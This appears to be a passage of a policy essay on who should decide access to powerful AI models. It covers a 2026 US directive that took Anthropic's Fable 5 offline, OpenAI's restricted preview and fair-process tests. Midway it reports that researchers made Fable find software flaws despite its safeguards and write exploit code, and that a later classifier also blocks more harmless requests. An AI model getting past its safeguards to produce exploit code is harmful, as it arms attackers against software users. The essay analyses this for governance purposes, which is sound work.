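Suppose a company offers a programming tutor for students. Its purpose and likely consequences point to Tier 1, and its capability points to Tier 2. But the tutor can also work for hours with authority to act on outside systems, which is level 3 on the autonomy scale and points to Tier 3. The tutor goes into Tier 3 because the highest of the four ratings determines the tier, rather than their average of 1.75. The company can't lower the tier by calling the product educational.

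But one mistaken rating can also put a harmless system in a high tier. If a system belongs in Tier 1 on all four axes, and the regulator has an independent 10% chance of rating it too high on each, the chance that it ends up in too high a tier is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the regulator underrated systems equally often, it would have only a 10% chance of placing a system too low when that system belongs in Tier 3 because of one axis alone. The rule therefore errs towards restriction, which is sensible when the possible harm is catastrophic but harder to defend for classroom software.

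MAIAM is an untested proposal, and it gives more guidance on classifying systems than on choosing users. For Tier 3, it lists legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse as factors, but it doesn't explain how to weigh them, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a small security firm deserves access. The paper acknowledges that restrictions concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish anyway.

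### What happened when the US government intervened

Unlike a company or an advisory board, a government can make rules for every developer in its territory, use secret intelligence about attackers, and claim a mandate from voters. The United States tried out some of these powers in June 2026.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which they and the government would choose together. The order stated that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. The agencies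 had until 1 August to work out the details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Within days the government used a different power, export control. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received a directive that barred every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the ban covered people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

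The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the background. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify a number of software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic then tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

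The government had some reason to worry. Fable differed from Mythos only in its safeguards, and Anthropic had warned that abilities like those of Mythos could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A jailbreak that gave access to those abilities would therefore be serious. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were about to appear. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for telling Washington in April that he "had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", but added that there was some truth in the warning.

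Security experts objected that the evidence didn't support the action. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, as the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Stamos works for an AI security company, but Anthropic's tests of other models also suggest this. If weaker models can already do what the jailbreak allows, it adds little risk.

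On 26 June the government extended its influence to OpenAI, which complied with a request to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part, but The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer.

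OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. But the company accepted the limits as the fastest way to a general release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding who could use the new model without any law, process or oversight.

A few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that the government would let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable stayed off, although it had stronger safeguards. A reason for the difference is that anyone could sign up for Fable, while Mythos was going to known organisations.

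The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026), it was the first leading US model to go through a government access process of this kind.

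### Was the government a good gatekeeper?

The government acted quickly and made two competing companies hold back, which no advisory board could have done. Anthropic itself thinks that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that the directive didn't follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, made a similar criticism on LinkedIn, where he called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and argued that companies need predictable rules.

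Nationality was also a poor test of who is dangerous, because it gave access to American criminals and denied it to foreign defenders, including the British testers who had helped check Fable's safeguards before launch.

The episode also left unclear how voluntary the new system was. OpenAI agreed to a request, but two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic, a competitor, to withdraw its best models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may want to consider how that action affects companies' willingness to comply. It also points out that a truly voluntary review misses any developer that declines to take part.

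Governments also have favourites and enemies. Before the June directive, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. The reported reason for the directive was the jailbreak, not this dispute. But when a government gives few reasons for a decision, outsiders can't tell whether a grudge played a part.

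In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that the executive order still had no public criteria for trusted partners. It also criticised the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposed that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The research centres would be more independent of developers than of the government, because they don't depend on AI companies for money but do work for the agencies whose judgement they would check.

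### Leaving the choice to no one

People who favour open weights can cite all of this as a reason for having no gatekeeper. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) pointed out that the most advanced closed models already depend on data, computing power and expertise that a few companies hold. If those companies or their governments also choose the users, they can decide which businesses compete, which research gets done and which countries fall behind.

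Even a well-meaning gatekeeper is likely to put its critics, its competitors and people in distant countries last if it is cautious, short of staff or under pressure from its own government. If the weights are published, a journalist investigating the developer can use the model without permission, and so can a university in a country that the developer's government distrusts. In June 2026, Fable's users lost access to it overnight, while anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines could keep using it.

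One reply is that publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to. The working group itself notes that computing power, data and expertise also matter. Someone who can't afford the hardware for the largest open models will probably rent it from a cloud company, which can also refuse customers. Countries that rely on open models still depend on a few developers for the next version, and these developers sometimes choose who gets a new model first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

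The more serious reply is that a developer who publishes a model is still choosing for everyone, including people whom attackers may harm, and no court, parliament or regulator can reverse that choice. The working group therefore preferred openness, but with short delays and tests in proportion to the risk.

The argument about power is strongest where misuse would do limited harm and there is only one gatekeeper, and weakest for an ability that could kill thousands of people. Between these cases, open models can limit gatekeepers' power without replacing them. If a good open model is available a few months behind the leading closed ones, a company that unfairly refuses someone can delay that person's work but not stop it. Fairness matters most for abilities that are too dangerous to publish, because a refused applicant has no alternative.

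### Five tests of a fair process

Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that companies explain any action they take against an account, let independent reviewers hear appeals, guarantee response times, and publish their criteria and results. The table turns these recommendations into five tests for whoever chooses the users, and extends them to decisions about applications for access.

| Test | What it requires | Current practice |
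|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can see in advance what they must prove | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program meets this test with conditions for each tier. The US government's choice of trusted partners doesn't. |
| Reasons | Refused applicants learn which condition they failed | Anthropic tells Fable users when it blocks a request, but that doesn't explain a rejected application. The June directive gave no detailed reasons. |
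| Appeal | Someone who didn't make the first decision reviews it | Anthropic lets refused cybersecurity applicants try again, which is a second attempt rather than an independent appeal. |
| Outside audit | Outsiders check a sample of decisions | METR and other evaluators examine companies' models and safety claims, not their choice of customers. |
| Figures on refusals | The public can see how many people applied, how many failed and how long they waited | OpenAI has announced 2,000 approvals for Daybreak, but its August announcement gave no refusal rate. Anthropic's programme page doesn't give one either. |

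Neither Anthropic's cybersecurity programme nor Daybreak passes all five tests on this evidence, though Anthropic's does best on published criteria. Transluce's planned list of its requests and OpenAI's answers comes closest to passing the last test, but it covers only one evaluator that OpenAI chose, not the people OpenAI turned away. The Biosecurity Data Levels would pass the appeal test, but they are only a proposal.

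If a company published every sign of fraud it looks for, attackers would learn how to avoid them. But it can publish what honest applicants must supply, such as a registered business or proof of a project, and keep secret how it spots forgeries. The company could then tell a refused applicant that it couldn't confirm their employer, without revealing how it tried.

An audit can cover the parts that must stay secret. Suppose a company refuses 2,000 applicants. An outside auditor re-examines a random 200 of the refusals in confidence and concludes that 30 were mistakes. That is 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the company probably turned away between 200 and 400 people it should have accepted. The auditor could publish that estimate without naming anyone. Separate figures for each country and type of organisation would show whether small or foreign applicants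 fare worse, though the auditor would have to check whether their applications were weaker.

The same method works less well for approvals. An auditor can find approved applicants who didn't meet the published conditions, but not a patient attacker with genuine documents. Companies would also have to share what they learn later from monitoring, such as how many approved accounts they closed for misuse.

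Governments sometimes have to act before they can explain their reasons. A law could, for example, allow an emergency suspension that expires after a week unless officials give the company detailed reasons and a court or independent panel agrees to extend it. Officials would also need a standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a suspension. After the June dispute, Anthropic began to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would score low on the first criterion. The companies drafting the standard would benefit if it made suspensions rare, so someone else should set the threshold.

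The five tests allow several bodies to share the decision. A legislature or regulator could set the criteria, the developer could apply them from day to day, and an independent body could hear appeals and audit the results. Anthropic already reviews applicants for its highest cybersecurity tier together with the US government. But adding a second body makes the process fairer only if it can correct the first one's mistakes. If both must approve an applicant and nobody hears appeals, the second body only adds another chance of refusal.
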